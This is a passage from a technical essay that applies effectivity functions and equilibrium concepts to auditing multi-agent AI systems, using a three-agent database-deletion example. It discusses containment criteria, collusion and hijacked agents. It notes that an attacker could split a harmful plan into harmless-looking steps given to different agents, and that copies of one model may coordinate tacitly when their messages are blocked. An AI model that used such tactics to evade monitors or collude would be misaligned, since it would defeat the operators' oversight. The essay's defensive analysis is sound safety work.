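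A designer may also want every Nash equilibrium to be Pareto optimal, as under the kingmaker rule. Schmeidler and Hurwicz called such game forms *acceptable*. An effectivity function has an acceptable game form if and only if it meets all the conditions above and this one:

if B ∈ E(C), D ∈ E(C′) and C ∩ C′ = ∅, then B ∪ D = A

Two coalitions with no common member must not both be able to exclude the same outcome, or the agents can end up in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than that outcome. Suppose every agent likes the outcome best and is indifferent between all the others. If both coalitions exclude it, no single agent can bring it back, because each agent belongs to at most one of the coalitions and the other still excludes it. This explains the bad equilibrium of the strike-out rule, where either of two agents could exclude the repair that both wanted.

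It follows that at most one agent may have any power of its own. Suppose agent 1 can exclude outcome y and agent 2 can exclude outcome x. The two outcomes must differ, since separate coalitions must not be able to exclude the same one. The agents other than agent 2 therefore cannot exclude x, so {x} belongs to E*(2), and {y} belongs to E*(1) for the same reason. These sets are disjoint, which violates the condition for Nash equilibrium. An operator who gives two agents a veto each, even over different outcomes, must accept that some preferences will lead to no equilibrium, or to one that leaves everybody worse off than necessary.

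That need not be a reason to remove the vetoes. For effectivity functions that meet the condition for Nash equilibrium, *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* describes a game form with a weaker guarantee. If an equilibrium of this game form is not Pareto optimal, another equilibrium is, and it is at least as good for every agent.

Strong equilibria require a different kind of power structure. Some game form has a strong Nash equilibrium for all preferences if and only if the effectivity function is maximal and *convex*, which means:

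if B ∈ E(C) and D ∈ E(C′), then B ∩ D ∈ E(C ∪ C′) or B ∪ D ∈ E(C ∩ C′)

The test applies whenever two coalitions can each force the outcome into some set. Either the two coalitions together must be able to force it into the overlap of the sets, or their shared members must be able to force it into the union. For maximal effectivity functions, passing this test is equivalent to having a non-empty core for all preferences. The powers in the database example fail it. Agents 1 and 2 can force {a}, and agents 2 and 3 can force {b}. These sets do not overlap, and agent 2, the only shared member, cannot force {a, b}.

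Maximality is necessary because of conflicts like the one over the shirts. Suppose a coalition cannot force the outcome to be in B, and the other players cannot force it to be outside B. If the coalition's members want an outcome in B and everyone else wants one outside it, the losing side can always jointly change strategies to make all its members better off.

A *coalition-proof* equilibrium is less demanding than a strong one because it only has to withstand plans that no smaller group within the deviating coalition would want to abandon. *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* shows that some game form always has such an equilibrium if and only if the effectivity function is maximal and superadditive. The database powers meet both conditions, so a designer could find a rule with a coalition-proof equilibrium even for the cyclical rankings that leave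 the core empty.

The table below applies the three main conditions to the examples.

| Powers | Some rule always has a Nash equilibrium | Some rule always has one, and only Pareto optimal ones | Some rule always has a strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two people chooses a shirt | no | no | no |
| Any two of three agents have full control | yes | yes | no |
| Each of two agents can exclude any one of three outcomes | yes | no | yes |

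No row has a yes in both of the last two columns. Dutta (1984), in *Effectivity Functions and Acceptable Game Forms*, proved that no game form can be acceptable and also have a strong equilibrium for all preferences. With the definitions used here, the result requires at least three outcomes and no agent with full control. A game form in which a dictator picks the outcome has both properties, and so does the kingmaker rule with only two outcomes.

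The conflict follows from the conditions above. Suppose a game form had both properties, and a coalition could exclude some outcome x. The remaining agents could not also exclude x, so by maximality the coalition could force x. Forcing x would exclude every other outcome, so by the same argument the coalition could force each of those too. Every coalition would therefore have either full control or no power, and the agents outside any powerless coalition would have full control.

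If agent i belongs to the smallest coalition with full control, two other coalitions must also have full control: everyone except i, and i together with everyone outside the smallest coalition. Each agent belongs to exactly two of these three coalitions. With three or more outcomes, the agents can therefore have cyclical rankings like those in the Condorcet paradox, which leave the core empty and rule out a strong equilibrium.

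A designer who wants to avoid every bad equilibrium needs to distribute power differently from one who wants an equilibrium that no group can upset.

### From some rule to the rule in use

If a table fails one of these conditions, every rule with that table has the corresponding defect for some preferences. If the table meets the condition, at least one rule with that table avoids the defect, but the rule in use may still have it, as the voting rule's deletion equilibrium illustrates.

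Peleg's construction does even worse, because with the database powers it has no Nash equilibrium when the three agents have different favourite outcomes. An agent can leave an active coalition by announcing only itself, and can choose its number so that its own list decides. Only one coalition at a time can restrict the outcome, and it becomes inactive when a member leaves. In equilibrium, all members of that coalition must therefore already have their favourite outcome, and if no coalition restricts the outcome, all three agents must have theirs. Neither is possible when the three favourites differ. The kingmaker rule, which has the same table, always has a Nash equilibrium.

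With two agents, an auditor can say more. Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1975 that a finite two-player game form has a Nash equilibrium for all preferences if and only if it is *tight*, that is, if its effectivity function is maximal. This result applies to the rule in use, whatever its other details. *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) gives a short proof that also shows how to find an equilibrium. One agent plays as safely as possible, where possible avoiding strategies that could lead to its worst outcome, then those that could lead to its second worst, and so on. The other agent chooses a suitable best response. The cautious agent does not need to know the other's preferences. But if both play cautiously, the result may not be an equilibrium.

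*Nash and strongly consistent two-player game forms* (1995) shows that even for two players, the effectivity function does not determine whether a given rule always has a strong equilibrium. Determining that requires a more detailed description of what the players can bring about jointly.

With three or more agents, tightness no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium, and a rule that isn't tight can still have one for all preferences. In 2012, Andrew Volgin found a tight game form with three players and two strategies each that has no equilibrium for some preferences. *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that resembles agents handing a task to one another. Player 1 passes the task to player 2 or player 3. If player 2 receives it from player 1, player 2 can finish it with result p or keep working. After that, player 2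 can finish with result q or pass the task to player 3, who can finish with result r or pass it back. The last two steps can repeat forever.

Player 1 likes r least and p second least. Player 2 prefers r to p, p to q, and any result to an endless exchange. Player 3 likes q least and r second least, so it would rather continue forever than finish with r. Suppose player 1 passes the task to player 2, player 2 passes it on, and player 3 finishes with r:

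1. Player 3 would rather pass the task back, which makes the exchange endless.
2. Player 2 then does better to finish with p at the first opportunity, and plans to finish with q if the task arrives from player 3.
3. Player 1 now passes the task to player 3 instead, and the result is q.
4. Player 3 prefers to finish with r.
5. Player 1 goes back to player 2, who finishes with p.
6. Player 2 prefers to pass the task on so that player 3 finishes with r, and the players are back where they started.

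None of the 16 combinations of strategies is an equilibrium. For some strengths of preference, there is still no equilibrium if the players choose at random at each step. Yet this game form is tight, so its effectivity function meets the condition for Nash equilibrium. A different rule with the same powers would have an equilibrium for every set of preferences. *A counterexample to conjecture "Catch 22"*, a 2024 paper on a wider class of such games, describes examples without an equilibrium as sparse. But an auditor of three or more agents could not tell from the table of powers whether the rule in use was one of these examples.

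## Testing for harm under every possible assignment of goals

An auditor who knows the agents' powers but not their goals can still check the worst case. The auditor chooses a *harm set* H of outcomes to rule out, allows the agents any goals, and asks which coalitions could bring about an outcome in H. In the database example, H contains only deletion.

"Could bring about" has at least three meanings, and each leads to a different test. In the table below, C is the coalition being tested, A is the set of all outcomes, and N is the set of all agents.

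| Test | Alarm if | What the auditor knows if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Force test | C can force H: H ∈ E(C) | for every plan of C, the others have some answer that avoids harm |
| Prevention test | the others cannot force the outcome to stay outside H: A∖H ∉ E(N∖C) | the others have one plan that avoids harm whatever C does |
| Possibility test | some combination of strategies leads to H: H ∈ E(N) | harm cannot occur, whatever anyone does |

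The tests become more sensitive from top to bottom. If C can force H, the others cannot keep the outcome outside H, because if both were possible, superadditivity would require an outcome that is both in H and outside it. If the others cannot keep the outcome outside H, at least one combination of strategies must lead to an outcome in H. The effectivity function is enough to run all three tests.

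The force test and the prevention test can give different results, as a small example shows. Two agents simultaneously choose which of two servers to restart, and the service fails if they choose the same one. As with Gibbard's shirts, neither agent alone can force a match or a mismatch. The force test therefore raises no alarm for either agent, but the prevention test raises one for both. The service may fail even if both agents want to keep it running.

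In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) uses a game with this structure to prove that when a coalition cannot force an outcome, its opponents may still be unable to prevent it. Wang therefore warns against treating inability to force harm as "a complete safety guarantee".

Wang's laws of inability also affect how the auditor should choose H. Suppose that deleting the database and publishing its private records are both harmful, and that agent 1 can leave agent 2 with no other options. Agent 1 can then force one of the two harms to occur, but cannot choose which. An auditor who tested each harm separately would miss this power, so H should contain every harmful outcome. A coalition that cannot force the outcome to be in H cannot force it to be in any subset of H either.

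Since a coalition never loses power by gaining a member, the auditor can summarise the results by listing the smallest coalitions that cause an alarm.

### Seven of 27 assignments

In the database example, no single agent can force or prevent deletion, but any pair can do both. The force test and the prevention test therefore give an alarm for each of the three pairs and for the group of all three, but not for any single agent. The possibility test also gives an alarm. The three tests give the same results under the voting rule and the kingmaker rule.

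The auditor might next ask under which goals a coalition would both want deletion and be able to force it. Each of the three agents can have any of three favourite outcomes, so there are 27 possible assignments of favourites. Exactly two agents favour deletion in six of them (three possible pairs, times two other favourites for the remaining agent), and all three favour it in one, so seven assignments contain a pair that wants deletion.

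Seven out of 27 is about 26%, but this is the probability of such a pair only if every agent is equally likely to favour each outcome and the agents' goals are independent. Nothing in the rules supports either assumption. If each agent independently favours deletion with probability p, the probability that at least two do is 3p² − 2p³. This is 26% when p is one third, but only about 0.03% when p is 1%. If the three agents run on the same model with the same instructions, their goals may always coincide. The probability is then p, which at 1% is more than thirty times the probability for independent agents.

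The fraction also depends on how finely the auditor describes the outcomes. Suppose the auditor splits "leaving the database alone" into two outcomes, one with a warning to the operator and one without. Ten of the 64 possible assignments, about 16%, now contain a pair that favours deletion, but the database is no safer than before. Indices of voting power, including those applied to the European Union, depend on similar assumptions about what is equally likely.

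Counting first choices also leaves out agents that would settle for deletion. Without ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to assign full rankings, and in 56 of them at least two agents rank deletion first. In another 12, only one agent ranks deletion first, but it is still the only outcome in the core. For example, agents 1, 2 and 3 might rank the outcomes cab, acb and bca. Agents 1 and 3 then prefer deletion to a repair, and agents 1 and 2 prefer deletion to leaving the database alone.

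### Guarantees, misses and false alarms

The main strength of a worst-case audit is that its guarantees do not depend on the agents' goals. The prevention test raises no alarm for any single database agent, so whichever agent turns hostile, the other two have a joint strategy that saves the database. This remains true if a new prompt or further training changes the hostile agent's goals. However, the guarantee holds only if the other two use that strategy. Under the kingmaker rule, for instance, protection against agent 3 requires agent 1 to pick agent 2, and agent 2 to name something other than deletion.

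Deletion can happen even when fewer than two agents want it. The voting rule has a deletion equilibrium even when no agent wants deletion, and the kingmaker rule leads to deletion under the rankings acb, cab and bac, although only agent 2 ranks it first. An auditor who somehow confirmed that agents 1 and 3 both prefer a repair to deletion, and relied on the force test to clear agent 2, would miss the kingmaker case.

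The audit also produces false alarms. It flags every pair even if all three agents want a repair and no pair would ever use its power to delete. The operator could respond by giving each agent a veto over deletion, so that only all three together could force it, but agents with separate vetoes may block an outcome that all of them want. The possibility test gives the most false alarms, because a system fails it if any combination of actions can delete the database.

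### Full inability as a criterion for containment

The force test covers only one side of a coalition's power. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) covers both by sorting coalitions into four categories, depending on whether they can make a proposition true and whether they can make it false.

| Category | Can make it true | Can make it false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | any pair of database agents, for "the database is deleted" |
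| Positive determination | yes | no | one of several monitors that can each trigger an emergency shutdown, for "a shutdown occurs" |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | a member of a board that requires unanimous consent, for "the motion passes" |
| Full inability | no | no | any single database agent, for "the database is deleted" |

If a coalition has full control, everyone outside it is fully unable. The converse is false in the server example, where both agents are fully unable to determine whether the service fails, but neither has full control. The converse holds when the effectivity function equals its polar, as in the database example.

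Wang suggests full inability as a criterion for containing AI systems. Under this criterion, a system must be unable to force a security breach and also unable to guarantee that no breach occurs, because it might use the power to guarantee this as leverage.

The database example raises doubts about this criterion. Each agent is fully unable to determine whether the database is deleted, but under the kingmaker rule, once agent 1 has picked agent 2, agent 2's choice alone decides the outcome. Wang notes that a fully unable agent can still matter as part of a larger group, but later in the same paper describes a fully unable coalition as "strategically irrelevant" and suggests that it cannot be responsible for the outcome. This does not follow, because full inability means that an agent has no guaranteed control, and such an agent can still make the decisive choice.

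Under the criterion, a safeguard can also count as a defect. Suppose the operator changes the rules so that deletion requires the consent of all three agents. Each agent can now prevent deletion, so none is fully unable. Wang's measure of robustness, the size of the smallest coalition that is not fully unable, therefore falls from two to one. Yet deletion is now harder to bring about on purpose, since only one of the 27 assignments of first choices contains a coalition that both wants deletion and can force it, down from seven.

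Wang's concern about leverage is reasonable if only one agent can stop the harm, since that agent could demand something in return. But when three agents each have a veto, one gains little by threatening to withhold its own, because either of the others can still block deletion. The prevention test distinguishes these cases by checking whether the other agents can prevent the harm without a given agent's help.

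Full inability is not enough for containment either, as the server example shows. Wang acknowledges that it does not guarantee safety and recommends combining it with powers for trusted supervisors. But if the supervisors can prevent the harm whatever the system does, superadditivity already implies that the system cannot force it. Full inability would then add only that the system cannot prevent the harm, which does not help contain the system. The prevention test is therefore better when one of the two results is harmful. Full inability is more useful when an agent should not be able to force either result, for example whether or not the operator shuts it down.

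Wang proves a result that helps when the proposition has unclear limits. If a coalition is fully unable with respect to both the narrowest and the widest definition, it is also fully unable with respect to every definition in between. The prevention test needs only the widest definition, because others who can prevent the most broadly defined harm can also prevent any narrower one.

### Components that may do anything

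Computer scientists were designing systems for the worst case long before AI agents existed. In a *Byzantine* fault, a component may behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending different information to different parts of the system. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that one Byzantine fault can defeat any three-processor system that doesn't use digital signatures. People had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

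The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can pass messages to one another. Loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, while traitors may do anything. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander orders it to. A disloyal commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. In general, coping with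 m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, unless they can send signed messages that nobody can forge.

Three database agents can nevertheless withstand one of them behaving arbitrarily under the voting rule. If all three plan to vote for a repair, no single agent can change the result by departing from the plan. This does not contradict the bound, because the example assumes a reliable program that counts the votes and carries out the result. If the agents had to agree on the result by exchanging unsigned messages, three would not be enough.

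Under the kingmaker rule, none of the 18 plans stays safe if any one agent may depart from it, because agent 1 must pick agent 2 or agent 3, and the chosen agent can then name deletion. Under the voting rule, four of the 27 combinations of votes stay safe whichever single agent departs.

The two rules have the same effectivity function but differ in fault tolerance. The prevention test shows that, for each agent, the other two have some plan that protects the database from it, whereas fault tolerance requires a single plan that works whichever agent is faulty. Under the kingmaker rule, agent 1 must pick agent 2 to guard against agent 3 and agent 3 to guard against agent 2, so it needs to know which of them is faulty. This difference doesn't depend on the agents' goals, so even a pure worst-case audit can require the full rules as well as the table of powers.

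### Colluders and agents with unexpected goals

Byzantine models assume that the loyal components simply follow instructions. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), instead assume that most agents pursue known interests, some of them may collude, and a few may do anything. They define two properties of a combination of strategies:

- It is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k agents can change its strategies so that even one of its members gains.
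- It is *t-immune* if the remaining agents end up no worse off whatever any t agents do.

A *(k, t)-robust* combination is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever those t agents do.

For coalitions of up to k agents, k-resilience is stricter than the condition for a strong Nash equilibrium, which rules out only changes that benefit every member. Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter condition because one agent might control the others, for instance by hijacking several computers in a network, or might threaten or pay them to go along.

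Immunity is a worst-case condition on goals, equivalent to selecting up to t agents by chance and replacing their preferences with any others. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) compares these agents to faulty or hostile components but notes that they could be perfectly rational. Abraham and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, where sharing seemed to have drawbacks and no benefit for users. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

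An equilibrium can be resilient without being immune. Suppose all three database agents want a repair. Under the voting rule, a unanimous vote for repair is resilient to coalitions of any size, because every agent already gets its favourite outcome, and it is also 1-immune. Under the kingmaker rule, an equilibrium in which every agent names repair is equally resilient, but it is not 1-immune, because the chosen agent could name deletion. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a similar situation among bargaining agents, who can withstand collusion by groups of any size but not one agent that behaves unexpectedly.

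Immunity does not imply safety, because it protects the agents' payoffs without reference to the auditor's harm set. When everyone wants a repair, the unanimous vote for deletion is 1-immune too, since no single agent can change the result. It is not 2-resilient, because any two agents would gain by switching to repair together. An auditor could therefore exclude this equilibrium by assuming that pairs act on their shared interests, but that would again require knowing what the agents want.

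Robust equilibria do not always exist, but Abraham and colleagues construct them for an important task, in which agents compute a joint result from private information without a trusted intermediary. The number of agents required depends on what the designer knows. Tolerating one self-interested deviator and one arbitrary agent takes:

- at least seven agents if the designer does not know how strongly the agents value the result;
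- at least six if the designer does know this;
- at least four if the designer knows this and can also use cryptography, provided that a very small gain from cheating is acceptable.

Even the seven-agent version assumes that the agents with ordinary interests care only about who obtains the result and never prefer to go without it. All versions also require the agents to act in synchronised rounds. The general condition for the first version is n > 3k + 3t, where n is the number of agents. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, when n is at or below this bound, agents cannot in general replace a trusted intermediary by talking among themselves unless they know one another's preferences. Information about goals can therefore partly make up for having fewer agents.

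### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

Economists who design auctions and voting rules have studied another kind of worst case. Their models often assume that the designer and the agents share a lot of knowledge, such as how likely each agent is to have particular preferences. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), consider this assumption too strong. They allow agents a much wider range of beliefs about one another and ask what conditions a rule must satisfy to work under all of these beliefs.

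In many settings, a rule works for all beliefs the agents might hold exactly when it meets an *ex post* condition. Each agent must be willing to keep to its strategy even if it learns everyone else's private information, as long as the others keep to theirs. The two requirements are not equivalent in general, but Bergemann and Morris prove that they are when the designer wants one specific outcome for each possible state of the agents' information, or when the rule can use unrestricted payments.

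This approach drops assumptions about agents' beliefs but still assumes that they do what is best by their own preferences, so it does not protect against agents that act arbitrarily. It aims to produce the outcome the designer has chosen for each set of preferences, and that outcome could itself be harmful.

The ex post condition can even conflict with the force test. If each agent's preferences depend only on its own information, the condition requires every agent to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on the agents' rankings, only a dictatorship meets this requirement. A dictator could delete the database without any other agent's help, which no agent can do under the voting rule or the kingmaker rule.

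The conflict disappears if the operator does not need deletion and removes it from the possible outcomes. The agents can then decide by majority vote whether to repair the database or leave it alone. Each agent does best to vote for the outcome it prefers, whatever it believes about the others, and no combination of votes can delete the database.

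## The assumption that a coalition can coordinate and enforce a plan

All three tests for harm treat a coalition as if one decision-maker controlled its members. This assumption comes from the effectivity function, whose definition requires only that a suitable joint strategy exist. Real agents also have to find the strategy, expect one another to follow it, exchange the information it requires, and keep to it when one of them could gain by deviating.

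The assumption is reasonable in some settings. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* points out that members of parliaments and committees can coordinate their strategies because they can talk to one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats understanding, communication and commitment as separate capabilities that AI agents may lack, and adds institutions as a support when these capabilities are not enough. Wang notes that a coalition able to ensure a result may still fail to choose the actions that would bring it about.

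### Finding the plan

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber at a safe whose code the banker has set to 23087. Typing a wrong code locks the robber in. The robber has a strategy that opens the safe, namely typing 23087, and knows that such a strategy exists, but does not know which code is right. An effectivity function calculated from the actual code would still list the robber as able to force the safe open.

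Jamroga and Ågotnes count only *uniform* strategies as ones an agent can carry out. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. They then distinguish four levels of ability, from strongest to weakest:

1. The agent has a winning strategy and knows which one it is.
2. The agent knows that it has a winning strategy, but not which one.
3. The agent has a winning strategy, but may not know this.
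4. The agent may happen to act in a way that wins, although no uniform strategy describes this behaviour.

The robber is at the second level. According to *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), several works on games with imperfect information suggest that a logic of coalitional power should recognise only the first level.

Groups can also lose power because each member sees only part of the situation. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, two robots each receive one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and each sees only its own card. The ace beats the other two cards, and the king beats the queen. The first robot may swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, the second may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. The robots win together if the first ends up with the better card.

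For each of the six possible deals, some pair of moves wins, so robots that saw both cards could always win. But if the first robot holds the queen, it must swap when the second holds the king and keep its card when the second holds the ace. It cannot tell these deals apart, so the best plan the robots can agree on in advance wins only five of the six deals. Some models make assumptions that remove this problem. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015), for example, assumes that coalition members share what they know before acting.

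The database agents can face the same problem. As the discussion of fault tolerance showed, agent 1 can guard against a faulty agent under the kingmaker rule only if it knows which agent is faulty. Suppose the agents know that an attacker has hijacked either agent 2 or agent 3. Whichever of the two is loyal knows that the other is hijacked, but warning agent 1 does not help, because the hijacked agent can make the same accusation. Under the voting rule, the loyal agents can identify a plan that works without knowing which agent is hijacked.

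A group does not always have to find the plan itself. Jamroga and Ågotnes give the example of a company that hires consultants to work out a strategy for its staff to carry out. Duijf and Broersen (2016) point out in *Representing Strategies* that no member needs to know the whole plan, as long as each knows its own part. An attacker who could write to several agents' inputs might therefore give each agent one harmless-looking step. An auditor who questioned the agents separately might then find that none of them could describe the attack.

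### Expecting the others to follow it

*The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) studies the uncertainty that agents face when they move at the same time, even if they know the rules and the current situation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives an example in which two players both like mutual cooperation best, but one may refuse to cooperate for fear that the other will refuse. The unanimous vote to delete a database that every agent wants to repair is similar, because each agent votes for deletion expecting the others to do the same.

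Players can also be uncertain about what the others know. In one example from *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014), two players have to make the same move at the same moment. Player 2 knows that the moment has come but cannot be sure that player 1, who does not know this, will move. The paper assumes that someone plans the joint strategy centrally and that the strategy is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The players can still fail to coordinate, because they may not know what point the game has reached.

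Coordination can also fail when several plans work equally well. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, argue that having a working plan available is not enough for joint ability, because agents may choose parts of different plans that don't fit together. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, give the example of two cars driving towards each other on a narrow street. The cars avoid a collision if both swerve to their right or both to their left, but the drivers can't work out which side to choose by reasoning alone.

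The problem grows with the number of agents and options. In another example, a group of people get separated in a city and have to choose a meeting place without contacting one another. If n people each choose one of m places at random, they all meet with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. With ten places, this is 10% for two people and 1% for three. The effectivity function still lists the group as able to force a meeting.

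The members of a coalition can sometimes coordinate by reasoning alone. Goranko and colleagues describe three robbers who want to steal a cake from a bakery and have to split up before agreeing on a plan. Casper has a crowbar for the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need in either case. They succeed if Jesper and the robber with the right tool go to the same entrance. Casper and Jonathan are each useful at only one entrance, so each does best to go to that one. Jesper will then meet one of them whichever entrance he chooses, and they will succeed.

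The effectivity function does not show how many plans would work or how the agents' parts fit together. An auditor needs to know both to judge whether the agents can coordinate without messages.

### Communicating, or matching choices without talking

If agents with the same goal can talk beforehand, they can agree on one of the plans. They can also coordinate through a shared convention. For example, Goranko and colleagues note that players who had agreed to always choose the alphabetically first winning combination would win every such game.

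People can often coordinate without prior agreement by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. Suppose two agents each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random choices match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

Language models can also coordinate tacitly. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how likely two randomly selected participants were to choose the same answer, adjusted for the number of options. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B, which are now well behind the best systems. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on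 the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their performance to human level or above. Models from the same family also coordinated much better than mixed groups did. Several copies of one model may therefore be able to coordinate even when an operator blocks messages between them.

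Communication can also give a group an advantage that the effectivity function does not record. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) describes a game in which three players each choose heads or tails, and players 1 and 2 win if all three choices match. They cannot force a win, because player 3 may choose differently. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, all three choices match a quarter of the time. If they secretly toss one coin and both play the result, all three match half the time, whatever player 3 does.

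### Keeping to the plan

When interests conflict, agents that have agreed on a plan may still break it. In Moreno and Wooders's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The two can jointly bring about mutual cooperation, which both prefer to mutual defection. But each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so an unenforced promise to cooperate does not hold.

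Agents 1 and 3 have a similar problem in the second case of the database example, where agents 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings acb, cab and bac. Under the kingmaker rule, if agents 2 and 3 name their favourites, agent 1 picks agent 2 and the database is deleted. Agents 1 and 3 both prefer a repair to deletion. They could get one if agent 1 picked agent 3 and agent 3 named a repair, but neither can achieve this alone. If only agent 1 changes its choice, the database stays as it is, which agent 1 likes least. If only agent 3 changes, agent 2 still decides and names deletion.

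Letting the agents talk does not solve the problem. Agent 3 can promise to name a repair, but if agent 1 then picks it, agent 3 does better by naming its favourite, b. Agent 3 has a reason to make the promise even if it intends to break it, so agent 1 has little reason to believe the promise. The core contains only repair because its definition assumes that agents 1 and 3 can make their joint move and stick to it. If nothing binds agent 3 to its promise, the likely result is deletion.

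Letting agent 1 read the proposals before picking solves this problem, as in the earlier version of the rule, because agent 3 has already fixed its proposal and agent 1 does not have to rely on a promise.

### Counting only self-enforcing plans

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) developed a solution concept for agents that can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argued that an agreement between such agents is meaningful only if it is *self-enforcing*.

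The definition of a self-enforcing change of strategies builds up from single agents:

- For a single agent, any change that makes it better off is self-enforcing.
- For a larger coalition, a change is self-enforcing if it makes every member better off and no smaller group within the coalition then has a self-enforcing change of its own.

A *coalition-proof equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no coalition can make a self-enforcing change. Every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

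Under the kingmaker rule, the joint move by agents 1 and 3 is not self-enforcing, because agent 3 would then switch to b. No coalition that includes agent 2 would overturn deletion either, since agent 2 already has its favourite outcome. Both deletion equilibria are therefore coalition-proof. The rule's third equilibrium, which leaves the database alone, is not coalition-proof, because agents 1 and 2 would both rather delete it and neither would want to abandon a plan to do so.

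Under the voting rule, the same pair, agents 1 and 3, can cooperate by both switching from the unanimous vote for deletion to a vote for a repair. Agent 3 cannot exploit this by voting for b, because agent 1's vote would still win. The move is self-enforcing, so the deletion equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

The following table compares the core with the outcomes of coalition-proof equilibria for the three sets of rankings used earlier.

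| Rankings of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Core | Coalition-proof: voting rule | Coalition-proof: kingmaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, abc, abc | a | a | a |
| acb, cab, bac | a | a | c |
| abc, bca, cab | empty | c | b |

The core is the same for both rules because it depends only on the effectivity function and the rankings. Whether a plan is self-enforcing depends on what each member can do after the others have carried out their parts, so determining this requires the full rules.

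Hans Keiding and Bezalel Peleg proved the result mentioned earlier, that some rule has a coalition-proof equilibrium for all preferences exactly when the effectivity function is maximal and superadditive. *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium* constructs such a rule. Each agent makes a statement that includes an outcome. If all the statements agree with agent 1's, that outcome occurs. Otherwise, the rule excludes outcomes that groups of dissenters could block, and agent 1's statement and one of the dissenters determine the choice among the rest. In the equilibrium, any group that could gain by changing its strategies contains a smaller group that would gain by betraying it.

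For the database powers, the kingmaker rule achieves the same thing more simply, provided that no agent is indifferent between outcomes. Suppose agents 2 and 3 name their favourite outcomes and agent 1 picks the agent whose proposal it prefers. The chosen agent already gets its favourite, so it cannot gain from any change. The other two could gain only if the passed-over agent agreed to name something other than its favourite and agent 1 picked it, but that agent would then break the agreement by naming its favourite. A coalition-proof equilibrium therefore always exists, even when the core is empty. This kind of stability does not prevent harm, because the stable outcome can be deletion.

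Coalition-proofness makes its own strong assumption, that agents break any agreement when they can gain by doing so. An agent that keeps its promises could make the joint move work. Keiding and Peleg note that if agents could sign binding contracts, any joint improvement might upset an equilibrium, and only strong equilibria would remain. The kingmaker rule has no strong equilibrium under the second set of rankings. The definition of coalition-proofness also considers only betrayals by groups within the coalition, not by members who team up with an outsider.

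### Errors in both directions

An auditor who assumes perfect coordination can overestimate the danger from a divided group. Swapping repair and deletion throughout the second set of rankings gives cab, acb and bca for agents 1, 2 and 3. Agents 1 and 3 now both prefer deletion to a repair and have the power to delete the database, and deletion is the only outcome in the core. But under the kingmaker rule, agent 1 cannot trust agent 3 to name deletion, so it picks agent 2, which names a repair. The force test correctly shows that the pair could delete the database, but they don't because they cannot trust each other.

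With the original rankings, the same assumption makes the auditor overestimate how well the database is protected. The prevention test does not flag agent 2, because agents 1 and 3 can together rule out deletion. They also agree that a repair would be better. Yet agent 2 gets the deletion it wants, because agent 1 would have to pick agent 3 to protect the database, and agent 1 expects agent 3 to name the outcome agent 1 likes least.

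If the auditor assumed that every group coordinates less well, groups that want harm would look less dangerous and groups that could stop them would look less reliable. That would counter both errors, but the auditor would then underestimate attackers that do coordinate. A cautious auditor could instead assume that attackers coordinate perfectly, while defenders can only follow instructions given in advance. These assumptions lead back to the test for fault tolerance, which the voting rule can pass and the kingmaker rule cannot.

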